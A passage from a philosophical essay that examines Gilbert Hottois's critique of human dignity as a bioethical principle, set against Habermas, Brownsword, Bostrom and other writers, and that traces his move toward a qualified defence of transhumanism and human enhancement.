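Hottois comes closer to showing this with a distinction he takes from the French philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi, who wrote a book on euthanasia, *Penser l'euthanasie* (2004). A principle is a general value that guides deliberation. Its worth may be absolute, but its meaning has to stay imprecise, or it turns into an ideology. A rule puts a principle into practice, so it must be clear enough to apply, and people must be able to revise it. Principles can conflict with one another, and different rules can express the same principle. Hottois says that if bioethicists respected this distinction, he could accept dignity as a vague principle and even welcome it.

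Hottois objects that lawyers and ethicists mix the two levels. When a text opens with dignity alone and doesn't define it, readers have to infer its meaning from the rules that follow. These rules then look like logical consequences of the principle and take on its absolute status. They are treated as beyond challenge, although somebody wrote them at a particular time for particular reasons.

The ban on reproductive cloning illustrates this. Article 1 makes dignity inviolable without specifying what dignity forbids. Article 3 prohibits reproductive cloning absolutely, and the chapter title indicates that the reason is dignity. The rule in effect justifies itself, because it relies on a concept of dignity whose content comes from the ban, with no independent reason such as danger to the child's health. If cloning became as safe as ordinary conception, a legislator who had banned it for safety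 would have to reconsider, but one who had banned it for dignity would not.

The drafters' notes only partly remove this circularity. They trace Article 3 to the Oviedo Convention and its protocol on cloning, so the ban has a source outside the Charter. But the protocol's preamble also describes cloning as contrary to human dignity, on the ground that deliberately creating genetically identical human beings turns them into instruments. People can debate that reason, for example by asking whether parents who cloned a child would necessarily treat the child as a mere instrument. Hottois is right that the Charter itself hides this question, but readers can find it by following the references.

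The notes also make the rules narrower than their inviolable status might suggest. According to the notes, Article 3 forbids only reproductive cloning and leaves legislators free to allow or prohibit other kinds. The ban on "eugenic practices" concerns organised programmes, such as those of forced sterilisation or forced pregnancy, which are very different from a couple choosing an embryo. The notes have no legal force of their own, but the EU treaty requires judges to take them into account.

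Torture and slavery raise a difficulty for Hottois, because the Charter forbids both in the same chapter as cloning. If an undefined principle gives absolute status to the rules under it, these bans gain that status too, which most people would welcome. He could answer that a ban on torture does not need to rest on dignity. Torture is wrong because it violates freedom and bodily integrity and because pain is bad, so the ban would survive the loss of any one of these reasons. The ban on cloning depends much more on dignity. He does not give this answer in the lecture, but it fits his remedy well.

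Hottois's remedy is to have many principles with no rigid ranking. He wants to place them around a decision, like beacons or guard rails, instead of beneath or above it. Decision-makers may subordinate one principle to another, but they should do so knowingly and remember what they gave up. He denies that this amounts to relativism.

Hottois had already seen something like it in UNESCO's Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights (2005). Escobar Triana (2012), in *Defensa de la diversidad y de la dignidad humana*, counts fifteen complementary principles in the declaration, none above the others. He also quotes an earlier book in which Hottois praised it for balancing modern and postmodern values. In the lecture, Hottois is less favourable and lists it among the texts that put dignity first. Both descriptions are accurate, since dignity comes first in the declaration but shares its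 article with human rights and fundamental freedoms. This suggests that Hottois objects to dignity standing alone, and that its place at the top of a list does little harm by itself.

Several unranked principles are still not enough for a legislator to decide how to vote. If dignity counts against cloning and freedom counts in favour, Hottois leaves the choice between them to public debate and democratic procedure. A majority could then ban cloning on grounds he thinks poor. He would have to accept the law but could keep arguing against it.

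### Habermas and the conditions of debate

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a reason for putting some matters beyond such a vote, without appealing to God or the soul. He is known for discourse ethics, the view that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in free and reasoned debate. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he asks what would happen to such debate if parents could genetically design their children.

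Children can resist the way their parents bring them up, and adults can reject what they were taught, but nobody can respond in this way to a genetic choice made before they were born. Habermas fears that people who learn that someone else designed them may find it harder to see themselves as in charge of their own lives. He also thinks that they could not be their designers' equals, because the relation can never be reversed. Since debate requires autonomous and equal participants, he proposes a "species ethics", a shared understanding of what it is to be human, to protect these conditions. Hottois sums up the result as a right to an unmanipulated genome and to a place in the natural genetic lottery, however unequal that lottery is.

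Hottois argues that Habermas retreated by building an ethics "outside the debate" and calling on law and politics to impose it. In his account, Habermas did so because ethics committees had shown him that well-conducted debate on the great bioethical questions often ends in several reasoned positions, some of which allow what he finds unacceptable. Hottois adds that Habermas remained confident in his intuitions about eugenics even after discussing them with the American philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Thomas Nagel, who did not share them. He compares Habermas's conviction to a faith, which he considers dangerous because those who hold it ignore objections and want the means to enforce it.

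Much of this is unfair to the book. In Habermas's strict sense of the word, dignity belongs to relations in which persons recognise one another as equals, and is not a property that people have by nature. He therefore separates it from the respect we owe to human life before birth. He accepts genetic intervention to prevent serious illness, since we can presume that the future person would consent. He also seems open to objections, since he concedes that the species ethics lacks the binding force of a strictly moral argument and doubts that he has even half succeeded in making his intuitions clear.

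Habermas's best reply is that voting has limits. A majority that abolished free speech would destroy the procedure that gave its decision authority, so a democrat can consistently protect free speech from majority votes. Habermas wants the same protection for the equality of future participants, who cannot take part in a decision about their own genes. Hottois is poorly placed to reject this kind of argument, because he too accepts foundational beliefs only within an open space where people can change their minds and leave their communities, and he would presumably not let a vote close that space.

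Hottois and Habermas disagree about whether an unmodified genome is one of the conditions of debate. Hottois has the better case. Nobody chooses their own genes, whether those genes come from chance or from a parent's decision, and people with very unequal natural gifts already argue with one another as equals. Habermas would answer that a designer, unlike chance, has intentions, and that living with someone else's intentions in one's body is different. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how designed people would see themselves, and he had no such people to ask. A claim this uncertain can justify caution, and perhaps a ban that parliament reviews every few years, but it seems too weak to justify putting the matter beyond debate.

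The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword makes a similar argument with fewer assumptions. In *Dignité humaine, loi bioéthique, et la base de la communauté morale* (2010), he agrees with Hottois that dignity is currently too disputed to give lawmakers clear guidance. He describes a "bioethical triangle" of utilitarians, human rights theorists and "dignitarians", who each give dignity a quite different significance. He sees no easy way to accommodate all three, which suggests a problem for Hottois's pluralism, because putting their principles side by side does not make them compatible. He proposes treating dignity as a precondition of any moral community, in which people aim to act rightly and answer for the choices they freely make.

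Lawmakers can test a technique against Brownsword's sense of dignity, which it would threaten if it stopped people from choosing or made it impossible to hold them responsible. Reproductive cloning does not obviously do either, since a clone could deliberate and answer for their actions like anyone else. A ban would need another argument, for example about the risks to the child. Hottois could accept most of this, although Brownsword sets one value apart from the rest as a precondition. It is also hard to see how this sense of dignity covers newborns, unless it includes those who will later be able to choose.

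### Dignity in law since 2009

EU legislation since the Charter became binding only partly supports Hottois's fear that dignity would be used as a principle on its own. The 2024 directive on the reception of asylum seekers, which FRA quotes, singles out "full respect for human dignity" before listing eight articles of the Charter, including the right to liberty. The 2024 regulation on asylum and migration management cites Article 1 alongside four others. Neither law concerns biomedicine, where he expected the problem, but both show legislators using dignity together with more definite rights. A 2025 document from the Council of the European Union also names dignity, freedoms, equality and solidarity together as components of the Charter.

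Scholars can still read an essentialist doctrine into the Charter. Schouppe's *The Notion of Human Dignity According to the Charter of Fundamental Rights* argues that dignity has an essential, innate core that its many legal uses cannot fully capture, which is the reading Hottois opposed. But Schouppe also finds ethical shortcomings in the Charter, so he doesn't regard it as a victory for the essentialist view.

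A Croatian case is harder for Hottois. Eurac Research's *The 1st of all EU-r rights* describes how a security guard searched a twelve-year-old boy, and went on to check his shoes after the police had concluded that there had been no theft. The boy sought compensation. A local court refused, reasoning that a child of that age had not yet formed a perception of his own reputation and dignity. Croatia's Constitutional Court overturned the decision, citing both the Croatian constitution and Article 1 of the Charter. The local court had made the boy's dignity depend on his own awareness of it. A theory that makes dignity depend on recognition by others could have protected him only if the others had recognised it, and the guard had not. The Constitutional Court relied on a dignity that the boy had regardless of what he or the guard thought, and its ruling did not require anyone to stop debating.

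## Human diversity, enhancement and Hottois's path to transhumanism

The human diversity Hottois defended includes differences that biomedical techniques might one day produce, so he had to face the question of what people would owe one another if some became far more capable than the rest. This question is harder than those raised by ordinary differences in size and age. Nobody would call the Croatian boy a lesser kind of being because he was smaller and younger than the guard who searched him.

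### Beliefs, bodies and species

Hottois often uses "diversity" to mean the variety of cultures, religions and philosophies within a society. In a 2004 passage that Missa quotes, he praises "pragmatic consensus", in which people adopt a common rule while keeping their different beliefs, partly because they can always reopen the debate.

Hottois also applies the idea of diversity to bodies. In his autobiographical notes, he complains that talk of postmodern diversity usually stops at culture. He wants it to include the mutation of species, since over a long enough time humans could develop into several forms of life that differ physically and in how they make sense of the world. Hottois (2014), in *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience*, placed a section on "techno-symbolic diversity" directly before one on the posthuman, so he still saw the two ideas as closely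 related.

Hottois's 2009 journal article extends his defence of diversity to nature and technology. Technoscience can help preserve natural diversity, for example through seed banks that keep plant varieties farmers no longer grow. But Hottois warns that a postmodern taste for variety treats diversity as an aesthetic matter and avoids the ethical problem of inequality and discrimination. This problem is especially acute for bodily differences, because a stronger memory or a longer life gives someone an advantage, whereas two religions can differ without either being better equipped.

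It is also unclear whether enhancement would make people more diverse. In the 2013 lecture, Hottois discusses a 2009 report for the European Parliament, *Human Enhancement*, which warns that a competitive society makes satisfactory behaviour look inadequate, so that people turn to medicine to correct it. If parents and employers all want the same traits, free choice could make people more alike. Hottois also reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that unguided evolution might eliminate whatever gives no competitive advantage, including much of art and friendship. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a single controlling power such as a democratic world government or a benevolent superintelligent machine, which he thinks could leave room for a wide range of life forms. Hottois finds these ideas rather trivial, but he offers no mechanism of his own. He hopes that technique will multiply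 forms of human life, but gives little reason to expect it.

### Bostrom and dignity by degrees

Bostrom, who taught at Oxford and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, published "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" in 2005. In this literature, a posthuman is a human descendant whom technology has changed so much that the word "human" no longer fits. In the dignity lecture, Hottois presents the essay as the opposite of Habermas's position. He says Bostrom finds two fears behind bioconservative bans. One is that altering human beings degrades them by damaging the worth that belongs to every human. The other is that superior posthumans would treat ordinary humans as inferiors.

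Bostrom accepts that the second danger is real but denies that it is inevitable. Slavery, genocide and totalitarianism arose before advanced technology, and he thinks a pluralist democracy that favours individual liberty is the best protection against them. He adds that such abuses come from deep ambivalences in the same human nature that bioconservatives want to keep unchanged.

The reply to the fear of degradation depends on redefining dignity as certain qualities and conduct, which some individuals show more than others, rather than a universal worth. Because the mind depends on the brain, and the brain partly on genes, biomedical changes might strengthen memory, self-control, tolerance or benevolence. Altered people could then have more dignity, in this sense, than we do. They might even have more autonomy, which Habermas expected genetic design to obstruct. Hottois does not clearly mark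 where Bostrom's argument ends and his own begins, but he says the point is only to keep people from deciding the matter in advance out of fear.

This works well as a reply to someone who thinks enhancement must make people coarser or less free. It does not answer someone who believes in intrinsic dignity, because they do not think dignity consists in good memory or self-control. They can agree that an altered person would be kinder and still hold that altering them was wrong. Hottois complains that his opponents shift between meanings of "dignity", but here such a shift helps his own argument.

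### Equal status among unequal people

Suppose a quarter of a country's people have had such treatment. They live to 150, forget almost nothing and are kinder than their neighbours. If dignity comes in degrees, they have more of it, which raises the question of whether they should also have more votes or priority for transplants.

Hottois can answer that dignity in this sense means excellence, and that excellence does not determine anyone's rights. We already admire some people for their courage without giving them a second vote. This answer seems right, but it assumes everyone has an equal status that does not depend on excellence. Intrinsic dignity is the usual basis for that status, and Hottois refuses to rely on it.

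The transhumanists Hottois discusses in 2013 mostly base moral status on capacities. He reports Julian Savulescu's view that a being deserves consideration because it can feel, suffer or reason, and that favouring our own species resembles racism. James Hughes, who directed the World Transhumanist Association, wants a democracy of "persons" instead of humans. His scale puts great apes level with young children and adults with dementia. This ranks apes highly, but a higher level could always be added, and posthumans might place themselves there. The movement's FAQ says posthuman persons could have "at least the same level of moral status" as present humans, which allows for a higher status. Hottois reports these views without discussing this difficulty.

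Hottois discusses the risk that individual and communal choices could split the species. He says the risk isn't entirely new, since humans have always divided themselves into races, castes and barbarians, and have learned to fight the resulting injustices. In his view, transhumanism would continue this work by extending respect for dignity and well-being beyond the species. The comparison helps him less than he thinks, because opponents of racial hierarchy could show that the supposed differences in ability did not exist, whereas some of the differences between enhanced and unenhanced people would be real.

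A threshold would give Hottois a better answer. Anyone able to feel and choose would count fully, and extra intelligence would add nothing, much as brilliant and average adults are equal in law today. This would protect ordinary people among posthumans, though comatose patients would still need some other protection. Hottois could also treat equality as he treats principles in general, as a human and historical creation that citizens adopt and defend. The problem is that people can also abolish what they create, and posthumans might have the power to do so. Belief in a shared essence is no guarantee either, since many slave-owners believed that their slaves had souls, but it would at least give the weak a claim that did not depend on the agreement of the strong. Hottois offers the weak good institutions but explains less fully why the strong ought to keep them.

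The price of enhancement could also create inequality. The British philosopher John Harris replies that spectacles, telephones and computers first reached a few people and then spread. Allen Buchanan and his co-authors argue in *From Chance to Choice* (2000) that genetic intervention could even serve justice by correcting the "natural lottery" that distributes talents and diseases unequally, provided the state regulates the market and helps widen access. Christine Overall, who is less confident, says that an already unequal society should not permit techniques that would further disadvantage vulnerable groups, and she puts the burden of proof on those who favour them.

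The comparison with telephones is limited, because a telephone becomes more useful when other people have one, whereas greater height mostly helps its owner while others stay short. Transhumanists distinguish such "positional" advantages from intrinsic goods such as health, and want to encourage the intrinsic goods. But many improvements are both. A good memory enriches a life and also helps people get jobs, so the first people to enhance theirs would gain an advantage over other people even if everyone eventually had access. Hottois takes this danger seriously but does not think it justifies rejecting enhancement. His 2009 warning seems to require more than taking the danger seriously, perhaps public funding or a delay until access is wide enough.

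### From the thesis to the movement

Hottois held ideas of this kind long before he read Bostrom. His 1976 doctoral thesis, which Missa quotes, contains the words "transhuman" and "posthuman". At the end of the thesis, Hottois writes that human beings no longer seek to affirm their ultimate dignity by accepting their nature and its limits, but through "the audacity and the risk" of denying that nature.

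This sentence is awkward for a future critic of dignity because it says what human dignity ultimately consists in and implies how people should live. Hottois later accused his opponents of doing the same. By this standard, someone who calmly accepts old age would have missed the highest human dignity. Hottois later saw a related fault in his early work. In an afterword dated 2017 in *Le signe et la technique* (Hottois, 2018), he lists the abandonment of an "essentialist and literary" philosophical style among his differences with the original book.

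That 1984 book is much darker than most transhumanist writing. In it Hottois calls humanity a "technical species" and mocks those who celebrate an evolution under human control. He thinks the futurist Alvin Toffler is naive for inviting people to take charge of their own evolution. To steer evolution, we would have to know beforehand what each experiment will do to us, but research proceeds by trial and error. Hottois calls this opaque and open future "black transcendence". He liked to ask what will become of humanity in a million years, and he thought no answer was satisfactory.

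In a shorter book of the same year, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, Hottois allows that people still have some power to slow or encourage technical development. He wants to try some possibilities and refuse others, rather than try everything or preserve natural humanity unchanged. His main criterion is to preserve the ethical sense, by which he means the feeling that human beings have value because they are the source of all value.

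Hottois's science-fiction novel *Species Technica*, written in 1981, dramatises the danger. In it, the philosopher André Gillian cautiously supports research into surpassing the human, then discovers that the scientists he admires have taken his son's brain to use in a machine meant to design humanity's successor. Missa regards Gillian as Hottois's double.

Hottois published the novel in 2002 with a dialogue in which Missa asks what he thinks of the transhumanists. Hottois replies that he had not known the movement existed. He shares Missa's impression that it is simplistic and naively optimistic, and expects any transhumanist changes to be far slower and more ambivalent than its supporters suppose. But he adds that the transhumanists may be "the true idealists of tomorrow". Missa thinks his question may have revived Hottois's interest in the subject.

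The place of the 2009 book in this development is only partly documented. The dignity lecture, which draws widely on the book, ends with Bostrom. In its conclusion, Hottois mentions philosophers who think one can fully respect persons while treating human nature as a product of evolution, open to gradual and "freely consented" transformation. He plainly sympathizes with them, but it is only an inference that these pages reflect the book. Missa moves from the bioethics to the later works without citing the 2009 book. The study of dignity may plausibly have led Hottois to Bostrom's essay and then to the wider transhumanist movement, but this too is conjecture. One certain link is Jean-Yves Goffi, who supplied the distinction between principle and rule and wrote the preface to the 2017 book on transhumanism.

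### An open-ended humanism

By 2013 Hottois was defending transhumanism, with conditions. He calls it, when "well understood", a progressive humanism that can absorb the technoscientific revolutions, including Darwin's. He thinks it can offer a new grand narrative after the decline of the religious and philosophical ones. This narrative has no final state, since the future remains open and largely unpredictable.

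Hottois also calls transhumanism's evolutionary outlook dangerous. People can apply it brutally and end up in an inhuman posthuman world. He does not think this risk can be fully removed, because people in a movement committed to freedom will experiment. The outcome therefore depends on keeping an orientation towards the good, which includes tolerance, respect for diversity, care for any being that can suffer, and respect for persons in a sense wider than *Homo sapiens*. Evolution supplies none of these values, so transhumanists have to take some from religious, philosophical and secular humanist traditions.

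Hottois considers those traditions' image of humanity partly obsolete and "pre-Darwinian", but he keeps their moral values, much as Sève wanted to keep Kant's. The belief that all persons have equal worth might survive in the same way.

In his short book *Le transhumanisme est-il un humanisme ?* (2014), Hottois asks whether transhumanism is a humanism. According to Missa, he answers that it can be if it avoids a restrictive definition of the human and recognises the importance of evolution and technoscience. In *Esquisse d’une caractérisation philosophique du transhumanisme*, Hottois (2015) sets aside short-term prophecy and enthusiastic catalogues of coming inventions. Missa explains that because real research is laborious and provisional, those who promise a new humanity within decades turn a philosophical hypothesis into a militant utopia. Hottois preferred to think in millions of years,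 and expected posthumans in the distant future to differ from us as much as we differ from Palaeozoic life.

Hottois (2017), in *Philosophie et idéologies trans/posthumanistes*, returns to many of these subjects, including justice, speciesism and the possible splitting of the species. La Vie des idées (2018) describes the book's perspective as "deflationist" and contrasts it with earlier philosophical studies that were very critical of the movement. Missa quotes the book's central hypothesis, that "ethically conscious" technical work on human beings is the best long-term bet for the species and its descendants. In 1984 Hottois had called the idea of steering our evolution an illusion. The two positions are compatible, because one can bet on such work without believing that we can control our evolution, but he had clearly become more hopeful. He still had reservations, and one heading in the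 2017 afterword refers to transhumanism's "supposedly good" will.

Hottois's interest in diversity also shows in a comment on Bostrom's forecasts. Bostrom compares four possible futures: extinction, repeated collapse, a stable plateau and posthumanity. He thinks extinction and posthumanity are the most likely in the very long run. In a note to the 2013 lecture, Hottois observes that Bostrom leaves out a mixed future, in which humans, transhumans and various posthumans coexist, perhaps scattered through space and without contact. Hottois considers this quite conceivable and supposes Bostrom would not rule it out. Distance would make it easier for such groups to leave one another alone, but groups sharing a planet would still face the problem of equal status.

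### In defence of the human form

The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to the desire for enhancement itself. As Hottois summarises him, Sandel believes that we should accept human nature gratefully, as a gift, and that the wish to master it distorts our relation to it. Sandel admits that this is partly a religious sensibility but thinks it also makes sense to secular people. Arthur Caplan replies that a gift needs a giver and that nature isn't one. Frances Kamm adds that mastery can serve good ends and that humility is not always a virtue. Hottois agrees with them that the serious problems are social and political.

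Caplan's reply does not answer Sandel's warning that control brings an excessive burden of responsibility, since this objection does not depend on there being a giver. Parents who can choose a child's traits become responsible for the traits they did not choose, and others may blame them for having a disabled child. Hottois could answer that vaccination also burdens parents, yet few people would abolish it for that reason. This answer works for protection against disease, but less well for temperament or intelligence, where nobody knows what the right choice would be.

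Other critics see a threat to what makes us human. The published summary of *Gilbert Hottois et l'ontologie humaine* accuses trans- and posthumanist ideologies of enslaving "human ontology", places Hottois among their adherents and calls for political regulation to preserve the "idea of man". The summary gives no argument for this charge, but the German philosopher Hans Jonas had given one in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that, as far as we know, only beings like us can take responsibility for anything, so we have a duty to ensure that such beings continue to exist. Jonas says we owe this to the idea of man rather than to particular future people.

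Hottois's 1984 criterion is very close to this, because he too wants to preserve the source of ethics. But he asks us to preserve a capacity, which someone with a changed body might still have. A person with an artificial memory or a much longer life could be as responsible as anyone alive today, and possibly more so. This is his best reply to defenders of the human form, who have to explain why the form matters if everything we value in it can survive a change.

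They can answer Hottois with his own scepticism. If nobody can foresee what a technique will do to us, nobody can promise that the ethical sense will survive it, and people who had lost that sense might not notice or care. Hottois can reply that it may not survive even if we leave human nature alone, since evolution and natural disasters will continue. That is a fair point over millions of years, but it gives little reason to hurry. His position therefore favours small changes that people can observe and, if necessary, undo.

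Heritable changes are hard to reconcile with the requirement that transformation be "freely consented". Missa mentions the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who edited human embryos in 2018 in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Resistance to disease is the kind of intrinsic good that transhumanists want to encourage. But the children could not consent, and they may pass the alterations on to descendants who cannot consent either. If consent is required, Hottois needs to say whether parents may give it for all their descendants.
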